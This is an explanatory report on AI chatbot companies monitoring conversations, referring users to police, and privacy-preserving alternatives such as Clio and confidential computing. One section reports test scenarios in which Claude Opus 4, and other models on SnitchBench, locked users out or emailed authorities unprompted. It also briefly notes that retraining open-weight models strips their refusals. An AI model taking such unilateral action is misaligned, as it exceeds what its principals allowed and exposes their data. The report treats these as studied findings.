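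Cases like this may be getting more common. A Tom's Hardware article linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) describes it as at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August. That count includes only cases journalists heard about, and OpenAI's 200 referrals in a single quarter suggest that most never make the news.

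### Which mistakes become visible

When a company fails to report an attacker, the victims are identifiable people with families. The Tumbler Ridge case also involves dozens of plaintiffs, a provincial government with lawyers, and a federal minister who can threaten new laws. All of them can point to a specific account that the company decided not to report.

A wrongful report produces much less evidence. The police may visit someone, talk for ten minutes and leave. That person might never learn that a chatbot company was involved, and has reasons to keep quiet about the visit. A lawyer would struggle to build a case on a short interview and a frightened family. People who stop confiding in a chatbot because they've read about such visits are even harder to find, because there is no incident to record.

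An arrest doesn't necessarily reveal the error either. The woman in Florida and the man in Brazil made the news because they were charged or detained, and readers first heard of them as people accused of planning a massacre or a child's murder. If a court acquits either of them, the acquittal will probably get less attention than the arrest.

Liability for ignoring known threats encourages AI companies to report more of what they find, but it also gives them a reason to monitor users less. British Columbia can accuse OpenAI of ignoring a warning because OpenAI's own monitoring found one. If the company had stored and reviewed nothing, there would have been no meeting of a dozen employees to describe in court. Courts could remove the incentive to monitor less by holding companies responsible for threats they should have found, but this would push companies to monitor everyone more closely.

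### Has reporting only increased?

If public pressure comes mostly from missed attacks, companies' rules should move in one direction. OpenAI's published statements allow a rough test.

| Date | What OpenAI announced | Likely effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | It may refer imminent threats to others, but not self-harm | Starting point |
| September 2025 | It may contact the authorities about a suicidal minor in imminent danger if it can't reach the parents | More |
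| February 2026 | It will report credible threats even without a stated target or time | More |
| April 2026 | It notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | Probably more |
| July 2026 | It alerts linked parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence | More, but to parents |
| October 2026 | ChatGPT will be able to end chats that fixate on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account | Unclear |

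Small changes in OpenAI's wording also suggest a broader policy on reporting users. In August 2025 the company said it "may refer" a case, but in April 2026 it wrote "we notify". The later statement referred to a "risk" instead of a "threat", and the harm no longer had to be "serious" or "physical". It also added the word "credible", which could rule out some cases, although OpenAI had already used that word to explain its decision of June 2025.

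The October measures are harder to classify. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI may pause an account if ChatGPT ends several chats for the same reason. This gives the company a way to respond to a worrying user without calling the police, so it could reduce referrals. Pausing the account could also cut off a conversation before the user revealed a plan that reviewers would have wanted to see.

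OpenAI still generally doesn't report adults to the police when they are at risk of self-harm. In April it still described directing suicidal users to crisis lines, professionals and loved ones. It also planned to let adults choose a trusted contact, whom it could notify if they seemed to need support.

So the published criteria for violence have moved only towards more reporting. OpenAI has released the total number of referrals for just one quarter, so it's unknown whether the number has grown. The record also covers little more than a year at one company, with one exceptionally bad case in the middle. A wrongful raid on a sympathetic family might reverse the trend, but this hasn't been tested yet. Google refused to back down after it reported the father over his son's medical photos, which suggests that a single such story may not be enough.

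### A duty to warn

Most Canadians in the Angus Reid survey wanted the law to require some reporting. The usual model for such a duty comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a patient at a university clinic in Berkeley told his therapist he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist informed the campus police, who detained the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

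The argument applies fairly naturally to chatbots. A company that has read a user's plan may be the only other party that knows about it, and making a phone call is a small burden compared with a death. A legal duty would also give reporting the authority of law, which a company's own criteria lack.

The therapist in *Tarasoff* had professional training, had met the patient, and was assessing one person. OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers, at a scale where nearly all alarming messages are harmless. The company often doesn't know who the potential victim is, so a duty to warn would in practice be a duty to call the police. The therapist in *Tarasoff* did alert the police, but the patient still killed Tarasoff.

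A duty to report, enforced through lawsuits, would also encourage defensive reporting. If a company risked damages for every missed attack but not for mistaken reports, it would send the police many weak cases. Legislators could counter this by requiring evidence of a specific danger, protecting companies that reasonably decide not to report, and giving wrongly reported users a remedy.

Some evidence suggests that such duties can backfire. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states that adopted mandatory duties for therapists at different times, and estimated that the laws increased homicides by about 5%. Edwards's explanation is that patients hide violent thoughts, or therapists avoid patients who have them, so fewer people get treatment. The estimate depends on comparing states that differ in many other ways, and a chatbot isn't a therapist. If talking to a chatbot doesn't calm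 violent people, discouraging them from confiding in it does less harm. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a reporting duty must save lives.

Existing law requires companies to report users only in some cases. US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, but it contains no similar general duty for planned violence. The Stored Communications Act lets the providers it covers disclose messages when they believe in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they learn of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it is debatable whether an ordinary chatbot conversation counts as hosting. Canada's government has threatened legislation, and California courts may have to decide whether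 such a duty exists under current law.

### Confidential chats

Some politicians want companies to disclose more, but Altman has argued for legal limits on who can obtain chats. In a July 2025 podcast interview, he said that people tell ChatGPT things they would tell a therapist, doctor or lawyer, and that a court could order OpenAI to produce those conversations. He thought they should have protection comparable to that of conversations with those professionals.

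Society protects conversations with doctors and lawyers because people who fear exposure won't seek help or tell the whole truth. The argument for protecting AI chats is that someone who can't afford a lawyer and asks ChatGPT about an eviction has the same need for confidentiality. Without it, opponents could demand a record of a poorer person's chat, while a richer person could have the same conversation with a lawyer in private.

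Critics can answer that privilege protects conversations with a qualified professional, who owes duties to the client and can lose a licence. A chatbot company has no such licence, and it may use the same conversations to improve its products. OpenAI also had its own interest in a privilege, because it was fighting a court order in the *New York Times* copyright case that required it to preserve users' chats. A privilege could make it harder to get evidence of a company's own failures, including for families who sue over a chatbot's advice.

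A legal privilege stops a court from forcing someone to reveal a conversation, but it doesn't necessarily stop a company from volunteering one to the police. Preventing that would require a separate duty of confidentiality. Professionals already work under duties of confidentiality with exceptions for danger, so a law could protect ordinary chats and still permit warnings.

Canadian law offers a possible model. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose information covered by lawyer–client privilege in order to protect the public. The court looked for a clear and imminent risk of death or serious bodily harm to an identifiable person or group. OpenAI's current criteria are looser, since a user doesn't have to mention a target or a time. If a legislature applied the Canadian test to chatbots, some of the cases OpenAI now reports would probably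 not meet it.

US law doesn't currently provide the protection Altman wants. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged. He reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the defendant couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data. By that reasoning, a company that changes its privacy policy to permit police referrals may also weaken its users' claims to privacy in court.

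### Reports by the model itself

In all these cases a person decided to call the police. In May 2025 many people came to believe that Claude might do so on its own. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing the model's tests and risks, reported that the model sometimes locked users out of systems, or emailed journalists and the authorities, when testers placed it in scenarios involving serious wrongdoing. It did this only when testers also gave it access to a computer's command line and told it, for example, to act boldly. In one test it found evidence of faked safety data in a drug trial and tried to alert US regulators.

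A post by Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, spread the finding without most of those conditions, and the behaviour became known as "snitching". Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, called it a betrayal of trust and told Anthropic to turn it off. Bowman deleted the post and explained that the behaviour wasn't a feature of Claude and didn't occur in normal use. The developer Theo Browne then built a test called SnitchBench and found that some other companies' models would also contact the authorities under similar conditions.

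The episode was partly a misunderstanding, like the confusion over Apple's two scanners, but the objection still holds. A business that gives Claude its files and email needs to know who might receive them, and it can't predict that if the model can decide to write to a regulator. Forged documents could also trick a model into accusing an innocent person. A human reviewer can be fooled too, but the company can identify the reviewer afterwards and ask for reasons, and one reviewer's mistake isn't repeated across millions of conversations.

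There is also an argument for letting models report wrongdoing themselves. If a model working inside a company finds that the company is hiding deaths in a drug trial, reviewers at Anthropic might never see the evidence, especially if Anthropic has agreed not to store any data. An employee who found the same files could report the company, and many people would think they should.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, accepts part of this argument. It allows that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders after exhausting other options. But Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, considers the stakes of mistakes high, and notes that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. For now, it wants Claude to treat unauthorised whistleblowing as essentially ruled out, though Claude can still object or refuse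 to help. Anthropic's staff decide whether to call the police, and in Florida they made that decision under criteria that the company hasn't published.

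## Users who hold back, leave or switch to unmonitored models

People who learn that chatbot companies report some users to the police can quietly stop asking certain questions, switch to another company, or run a model on their own computer. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or searches because they think someone is watching. It is hard to measure because unasked questions leave no record, so researchers have looked for sudden changes in what large numbers of people read and search for after news about surveillance.

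### Reading and searching after Snowden

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether the news changed what people read. It counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The topics came from a list of terrorism-related words that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. They included "dirty bomb" and "car bomb", but also "Pakistan" and "pirates".

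Penney fitted one straight line to the months before the revelations and another to the months after:

views = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*A* + β₃*m* + error

Here *t* counts the months since the start of the data, *A* is 0 before the revelations and 1 afterwards, and *m* counts the months since the revelations. β₂ measures any sudden jump or drop, and β₃ measures any change in slope.

Huge numbers of people had read the article on Hamas because of two wars in Gaza, so Penney also ran the analysis without it. Views of the other 47 articles immediately dropped by just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and afterwards they fell by about 26,000 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by about 15% at the same point, which leaves roughly 10 percentage points that the revelations could account for.

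There was no true control group, because everyone could read the same news, so Penney used articles on less worrying subjects for comparison. Views of the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles dropped by 26%, compared with 2% for articles on infrastructure such as bridges and ports. But views of articles on domestic security agencies dropped by 19% after Penney removed two with extreme values. Penney calls this drop statistically insignificant in the text, but the appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010, which most researchers would call significant. After a correction for similarity between neighbouring months, the drop for the security agency articles was no longer significant, while the drop for the terrorism articles was still 25%.

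The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) raises the more basic problem that the article counts covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so the two aren't strictly comparable. The move to phones could explain much of the gradual decline after June 2013, but is a poor explanation for a sharp drop in one month. The Boston Marathon bombing that April may also have drawn extra readers to articles about terrorism, in which case part of the drop was a return to normal.

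Google searches changed less. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) compared search volume for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the revelations, using independent ratings of each term's sensitivity. Penney puts the study's estimate at a 5% fall for privacy-sensitive terms. According to Priceonomics, users abroad cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "gender reassignment", but Americans didn't. Some readers concluded from the study that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration". Total searches kept growing, and only those of possible interest to the government fell slightly.

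The two studies make a modest chilling effect likely, at least in the short term. Neither can show who held back. Nearly all readers of an article on car bombs are harmless, but those who stayed away could have included a few dangerous ones.

It is also uncertain how well the results apply to chatbots. Nobody was being prosecuted for reading Wikipedia, so Penney suspects that readers feared being labelled deviant or criminal more than going to court. Chatbot users have more concrete reasons for fear, since companies have reported people whom the police then arrested. But the NSA's surveillance was secret and its exposure was a shock, while AI companies describe much of their monitoring in their policies.

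### What people say, and what they would say

People may distrust surveillance without reporting any change in their behavior. Among German internet users, mistrust of how governments and companies process data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority said they had changed how they managed their own data. Some of the others may have accepted the risk, or adjusted without noticing.

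An experiment can avoid some of these problems by telling only a random group that they are being watched. Elizabeth Stoycheff did this with Facebook users in *Under Surveillance* (2016). Some participants read a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity, and then all participants saw an invented post about US airstrikes. The reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular, mainly if they considered such surveillance necessary. So people who support monitoring can still censor themselves because of it. But Stoycheff asked participants what they would be willing to do and did not observe their behavior.

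Two studies from 2026 covered chatbot users with particular reasons to fear exposure. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion.

Fifteen of the 18 said they had deliberately withheld information such as their name, age or details of their health. One wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but didn't want to share that. Another was afraid to give ChatGPT specifics about her menstrual cycle and accepted that she would get only general answers. A third, who is non-binary, created a separate account and hid their internet address to ask about period cramps.

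Fifteen participants were comfortable or neutral about using chatbots for reproductive health in general, but six of the nine in states with bans avoided asking about abortion, mainly because of the legal risk. In the other states, four of nine said they wouldn't ask either, though some of them preferred more reliable sources. One participant asked Google's Gemini when to worry about bleeding during an abortion at home. Someone with the same symptoms who was too afraid to ask might wait too long to see a doctor.

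These participants mostly feared surveillance by the state, either directly or through subpoenas. An AI company can't remove that fear by promising that its own reviewers care only about violence, because the police can demand any records it keeps. Some participants also imagined that a chatbot would flag certain words along with the user's location. OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe their referrals that way, but users who believe it will still hold back.

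Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed 60 LGBTQ+ people and only 13 others about 15 situations in which someone might ask a chatbot for advice on health or relationships. On average, LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation. The 95% interval runs from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely, so it narrowly includes no difference.

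Privacy was one of several reasons. One man feared that a chatbot might be connected to a government effort to track transgender people, and tried not to "leave a record". Others distrusted the answers, preferred to talk to friends, or disliked AI altogether. Some, including a respondent who had asked a chatbot about sexuality before coming out, found chatbots more private than the people around them. Hobbs and colleagues point out that users who value a chatbot as a refuge also have the most to lose if their conversations leak.

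Both studies rely on self-reported behaviour, and Kaleva and colleagues interviewed only people who had used chatbots for this purpose. The studies are good evidence that some people withhold questions they have legitimate reasons to ask, but they can't show how many people do so.

### Measuring who leaves

Downloads and uninstalls show what people do, but usually not why. In January 2021, WhatsApp told its users to accept new terms on sharing data with its parent company, Facebook. Sensor Tower, an app-data company, estimated that downloads of Signal, a rival messaging service, rose from about 285,000 in the first week of that month to 17.8 million in the second. WhatsApp postponed the new terms for three months.

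Even this jump in Signal installs is hard to interpret. Many people had misunderstood the change to WhatsApp, which left messages end-to-end encrypted. Elon Musk had also told millions of followers to use Signal. And people could install Signal without deleting WhatsApp, which later passed three billion users.

US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day on 28 February 2026, according to Sensor Tower. OpenAI had just announced an agreement with the US Defense Department, after Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Claude soon became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store.

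The surveillance part of this controversy was mainly about the government using AI to watch Americans, rather than OpenAI reading its users' chats. People were also angry about weapons and the Trump administration, and some wanted to reward Anthropic. Many of them moved to a company that also scans conversations and reports users to the police. OpenAI had met Canadian ministers about the Tumbler Ridge shooting that week, which may also have influenced some users, but the timing of the jump points to the defence agreement.

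A percentage increase is also a poor measure of how many people left. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalls the app each day, a 295% rise means about four in 1,000. Some of those users will have kept using ChatGPT in a browser or reinstalled the app later.

Business customers provide clearer evidence about monitoring itself, since Microsoft and others restricted their use of Anthropic's most capable models in response to the company's storage requirement. But they had to consider contracts and confidentiality rules, so their response doesn't show what consumers would do.

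If a company tested a notice about human review on randomly chosen consumers, it would have to count cancellations and also check whether the remaining users had stopped discussing certain subjects, because people who hold back still count as active users.

### Models that nobody watches

A user who wants to avoid monitoring can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the numbers that determine its behaviour. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run these models on a personal computer. If the program doesn't send data elsewhere, the developer can't scan the conversation, ban the user or call the police, and has no record to hand over to a court. A copy of the chat may still be on the computer, where a partner or an investigator could find it.

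The main drawback of switching to a local model is weaker capability. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, needs 35 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone. A model with eight billion needs four gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop has, but usually gives worse answers. Someone who wants help with a difficult cyberattack therefore gives up more by leaving than someone who wants a hundred versions of a scam email. People can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests, so a local model can lack both monitoring and safeguards.

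Other services still run the model on a server but promise to keep less. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai removes the user's IP address before passing a question to the company that runs the model. Proton, a Swiss company, says that its chatbot Lumo keeps no logs and encrypts saved conversations so that only the user can read them. These services are easier to use than a local model, but the server still has to process the text, and an ordinary user can't check what happens to it there.

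A service that promises not to keep chats can still monitor them. It could score each message for danger as it arrives and then delete it, though it would miss patterns that emerge over several weeks.

### When closer monitoring catches fewer people

Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's users are misusing it. Under a lighter monitoring system, 10% of them leave to avoid it, and the company detects 70% of those who stay. Under a more intrusive system, 40% leave, and the company detects 90% of those who stay. If *N* is the number of misusers, *q* the share who leave and *d* the detection rate, the company catches *N*(1 − *q*)*d* misusers.

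| | Lighter monitoring | Closer monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers who leave | 100 | 400 |
| Misusers caught | 630 | 540 |
| Misusers who stay undetected | 270 | 60 |
| Total not caught | 370 | 460 |

The better detector catches 90 fewer people than the lighter system. It would catch more only if fewer than 30% of misusers left. At 30%, both systems would catch 63% of the original misusers (0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63).

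The example depends above all on the assumption that misusers are more likely to leave than other users. If 40% of all users left, the company would probably abandon the system because it had lost so many customers. But if the service has a million users and only 2% of the ordinary ones leave, the total lost is 20,380, or about 2%. The company could easily conclude from that total that the new monitoring had done little harm, even though 40% of the people it was trying to find had left.

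Such a difference is plausible because a fraud gang has more to lose from detection than someone who wants a recipe, and it can spread the cost of setting up a local model over thousands of victims. But fear of exposure also drives away innocent people, like the interviewees who wouldn't ask about abortion, so leaving doesn't show that a user has something criminal to hide.

The figures also hold only if misusers leave before the company detects them, nobody catches them elsewhere, and those who stay are as hard to detect as those who leave. The last condition is doubtful. If the most careful misusers leave first, the rest will be easier to catch, but the company will no longer be able to monitor the more dangerous ones.

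### Offenders who stay, and those who give up

Many offenders stay on services even though they could find out that they are monitored. Google and Meta still report large amounts of abuse material after years of scanning, and people still upload known abuse images to Claude, although these are among the easiest to detect. The Tumbler Ridge suspect returned to ChatGPT after a ban.

People may stay because they don't know about the monitoring, don't expect it to catch them, act on impulse, or need the best available model. These cases show that monitoring can keep finding offenders long after it becomes public, but not what share of offenders stayed, because the ones who left don't appear in the companies' reports.

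When organised criminals move to the same specialist service, it can become a better target for the police than an ordinary one. EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones that became popular with drug traffickers, had about 60,000 users when French police broke into its network in 2020. By 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests, according to Europol. A model running on thousands of separate computers, however, has no central server for the police to break into.

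Leaving can also reduce harm. A would-be scammer who switches to a weaker model may write less convincing messages, and another may decide fraud is too much trouble. In the invented example, suppose that each misuser who leaves does a fraction *h* of the harm done by one who stays and goes undetected, and that those who are caught do no further harm. The remaining harm is 270 + 100*h* under lighter monitoring and 60 + 400*h* under closer monitoring. These are equal when *h* is 0.7, so closer monitoring leaves less harm if leaving reduces a misuser's harm by more than 30%, even though it catches fewer people.

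That calculation leaves out the ordinary users who stay but hold back. If closer monitoring led 1% of the 999,000 ordinary users to drop a question about their health, 9,990 people would go without an answer. A company that counts deterrence as a benefit also has to count the harm to these people, who would not appear in its ban totals or cancellation figures.

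## Technical designs that monitor while revealing less

The people who avoided asking chatbots about abortion mainly feared leaving a record that the authorities could obtain. A company could ease that fear if it found misuse without letting its staff read conversations, or without keeping anything a court could demand. Apple's photo scanner used private set intersection and threshold secret sharing to hide innocent photos from Apple, but it could find only images already on a list. Nobody has a list of every dangerous conversation, so AI companies need other methods.

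### How Clio turns chats into statistics

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how Anthropic studies what people use Claude for without having staff read the chats. Suppose a user asks Claude to improve a CV for a nursing job in a small town. If the conversation falls into Clio's random sample, it goes through these steps:

1. A model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants and which language they use. Tamkin and colleagues call each answer a facet. The model has instructions to leave out private details, so this facet might read "improve a CV for a healthcare job".
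2. Software converts the facet into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Facets with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the facets into clusters. It places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each facet to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or too few conversations.
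5. A model reads a sample of the facets in each remaining cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
6. A model checks the summaries, and Clio removes any cluster whose summary contains private information.
7. Clio arranges the clusters into broader categories.

The analyst would see the cluster's title, such as "Help with job applications", and the number of conversations in it, but not the user's name, town or CV. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so the method is cheap enough to use on millions of them.

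To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute part of the gap to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the artificial chats worse. People who checked 200 summaries of real conversations judged 96% of them accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests.

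A model also graded the privacy of conversations and summaries from 1 to 5, where 3 meant the details might narrow the user down to a few thousand people. About 10% of 5,000 real conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first summary, the share fell to about 1.5%, and no cluster summary scored 3 or below. The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but it could miss the same details as the models that wrote the summaries. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that failures at different stages may be correlated.

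### Why a pattern doesn't identify a person

Suppose Clio finds a cluster of 500 accounts asking how explosives work. Most of these users may be students or novelists. The summary shows that the subject is fairly popular, but not which users, if any, are planning an attack. To find that out, someone has to look at the individual conversations.

Clio might miss a lone attacker, because planned attacks are so rare that even a large random sample may not include one. Even if the sample included the attacker's conversation, Clio would discard it if it resembled no others, or group it with conversations about fiction if it resembled a thriller writer's. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

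When Anthropic uses Clio to look for people who break its rules, it therefore drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* gives an assurance that the outputs contain no identifiable private information, but only for Clio "when used for these purposes", meaning the study of broad patterns. A user could easily miss that qualification and think the assurance covers enforcement too.

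The safety version of Clio is good at finding coordinated misuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts and removed them as a spam network. Clio also exposed accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic doesn't ban anyone based on a cluster alone, because a cluster can include innocent users.

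Aggregates are more useful for finding mistakes in the monitoring itself. Anthropic compared how often its classifiers flagged each cluster of conversations with how worrying a model judged those conversations to be. The classifiers had wrongly flagged CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A company can correct such errors without knowing who wrote the conversations, and reviewers will then open fewer innocent people's chats.

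Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and used it to let outsiders study Claude's users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) presents projects by groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each project covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts. When a cluster shows rule-breaking, Anthropic passes the aggregate finding to its safeguards team.

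Such findings can exaggerate misuse. *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that if a researcher asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even in harmless chats. The instructions for writing cluster titles also slightly favour descriptions of clearly harmful behaviour. A company that published such results without this warning could make its users look more dangerous than they are, and so closer monitoring look more necessary.

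The minimum cluster size also protects people less than it seems. If an attacker controls every other account in a cluster, the cluster's summary describes one real person. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this by planting conversations in their own copy of Clio. Knowing only a target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of artificial medical chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because the attacker wouldn't know when the sampling took place and the sample would have to include the planted chats. Anthropic invited outside testers to attack the released data, and they identified nobody, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the test assumed too weak an attacker.

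Even if Clio's outputs were perfectly anonymous, the original conversations would still be on Anthropic's servers. Users have to trust the company to restrict access to them, and a court can order it to hand them over.

### Servers that their owner can't look inside

Confidential computing is meant to remove the need for that trust. It runs software in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including the programs the computer's owner uses to manage it. Before sending any data, the user's device checks what software is running there, a procedure called remote attestation.

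Meta uses this method in Private Processing, which it announced in 2025 to bring AI features to WhatsApp without giving Meta access to people's messages. Suppose someone wants a summary of the unread messages in a family group:

1. Meta's server starts a sealed environment, and the processor encrypts its memory.
2. The processor computes a hash of the software inside and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
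3. The phone checks the signature and compares the hash with those of approved software.
4. If they match, the phone encrypts the messages so that only the sealed environment can decrypt them.
5. The model writes the summary there and sends it back encrypted.

If Meta added code that copied the messages, the hash would change and the phone would refuse to send them. Meta could try to get the altered version approved, but according to The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025), it has promised to publish the software images and a log of their hashes with a third party, so researchers could look for the change. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from Apple devices, works similarly.

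Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the people who inspect the code, and the WhatsApp app that performs the check, which Meta also writes. Meta acknowledges that dishonest insiders or a compromised supplier could threaten the system. In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta promised to publish parts of the system and extend its rewards for people who report flaws. These measures make a secret breach harder but can't rule one out.

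In 2026 Meta extended the technology to whole conversations with its chatbot. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* promises that "not even Meta" can read an Incognito Chat and that the company doesn't save it. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) considers Incognito Chat better suited to sensitive personal questions than a normal AI chat, though some questions about verification remain.

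If the promise holds, Meta can't search old chats for a pattern, have staff review a threat, or give the police a transcript. The model can still refuse a request, and a second model in the same sealed environment can check its answers. NCC Group (2025), a security company that reviewed the WhatsApp summaries, lists an "Output Guard" model among the components it examined. A guard like this could block dangerous instructions without anyone learning that a user had asked for them.

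A company could also program the sealed environment to send out an alert that identifies the user's account and describes the problem, for example "serious threat of violence, high confidence". But its staff couldn't see the conversation, so they couldn't do the review that removed most of the false flags in the invented example. A second model inside the sealed environment might do this as well as the reviewers. Without a second model, the alerts would be far too unreliable to send to the police, but they could be enough for a milder response, such as ending the chat.

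Sai Deep Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who leads work on such systems, argues that the systems can support strong safeguards without routine human access. But Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. A user who appeals against a ban may have to reveal the conversation to prove it was innocent. Outsiders have new code to check each time the company updates a classifier, and if the company publishes the classifier, people who want to evade it can study it too.

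Attestation also proves only which software is running, and that software could be intrusive. A government could order a company to make its sealed classifier look for political dissent, but the company would find it harder to do so secretly because anyone could see that the software's hash had changed. This partly addresses the fear, which Apple's scanner provoked, that monitoring will be secretly expanded to other purposes. It doesn't address the objection to searching people's conversations at all.

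### Image lists that outsiders can check

Apple's critics also complained that nobody could inspect the list of forbidden images. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (2023), by Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, proposes three cryptographic additions to scanners like Apple's to address this.

The first lets outside groups certify the list. A phone's owner could verify that several child protection organisations had approved the exact list in use, without seeing its contents. The second lets the operator prove that a particular lawful image isn't on the list. A newspaper could ask for this proof for a famous protest photograph without learning what the list contains. The third ensures that innocent users eventually find out if a false match let the company look at their photos.

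The company would still see matching images, and the scanner would catch only copies of known ones. Users would still have to trust the certifying groups, because a signature proves that a group approved the list but not that it was careful or free from government pressure. Proofs about individual pictures help only if someone thinks to ask about the right picture. Scheffler and colleagues say that technology alone can't fully solve the problem of trust in the list.

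The method also doesn't transfer easily to chatbots. A hash list has a fixed set of entries, so the operator can prove that a particular item isn't on it. But a classifier scores any conversation, including ones nobody anticipated, so proving that it didn't flag a hundred political chats would not show whether it would flag the next one.

### Warnings that stay on the phone

Some systems report what they find only to the user. Apple's warnings about nude images in Messages work this way for most users, and WhatsApp has a similar feature that looks for scams. Meta says the feature's model runs on the phone and message content doesn't leave the device. The company receives only anonymous totals, which it uses to check whether the feature works.

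Meta protects these totals with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result hardly depends on any one person's data. A simple version uses coins. Each phone secretly flips one. On heads it reports truthfully whether it has detected a scam, and on tails it flips again and answers "yes" or "no" at random. If *p* is the true share of phones that detected a scam, the expected share of "yes" answers is

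*p*/2 + 1/4

If 26% of a million phones answer "yes", the company can estimate that *p* is about 2%, but it learns little about any particular phone. A phone that detected a scam is three times as likely to answer "yes" as one that didn't (75% compared with 25%), so a "yes" raises the chance that the phone detected a scam from 2% to only about 6%. Meta's system may not use this exact method, but the example shows how a company can measure a problem while remaining unsure about each individual.

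Private warnings suit dangers the user wants to avoid. Someone about to send money to a fraudster benefits from a warning, but the fraudster would ignore it. These systems therefore can't replace monitoring for planned attacks. Users also have to trust the company not to change the software later so that it reports what it finds. Apple's critics had the same worry about its scanner.

### Short storage and access after a flag

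A company can also keep conversations in readable form but limit how long it stores them and who may open them. By default, OpenAI stores business customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse. Anthropic also keeps business data from its strongest models for 30 days. Its reviewers may open that data after it is flagged, and they can't alter or suppress the log of their access.

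Thirty days of stored conversations is enough to catch someone who tries hundreds of versions of a prompt in an afternoon. An attacker who took one step every two weeks would never have more than three steps in storage at once. Storing conversations for longer would show more of the plan, but would also expose more innocent conversations to hackers and courts. Both companies can already keep a conversation beyond 30 days if it is flagged or the law requires it.

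The company or an auditor can find an improper search afterwards by checking the access log, but the log doesn't prevent the search, so users still have to trust the staff.

### What zero retention leaves in place

Under a zero-retention contract, the AI company processes a business customer's requests without storing the content afterwards. Software still checks each request as it arrives, and the company's usage rules still apply. OpenAI also makes approved customers responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies.

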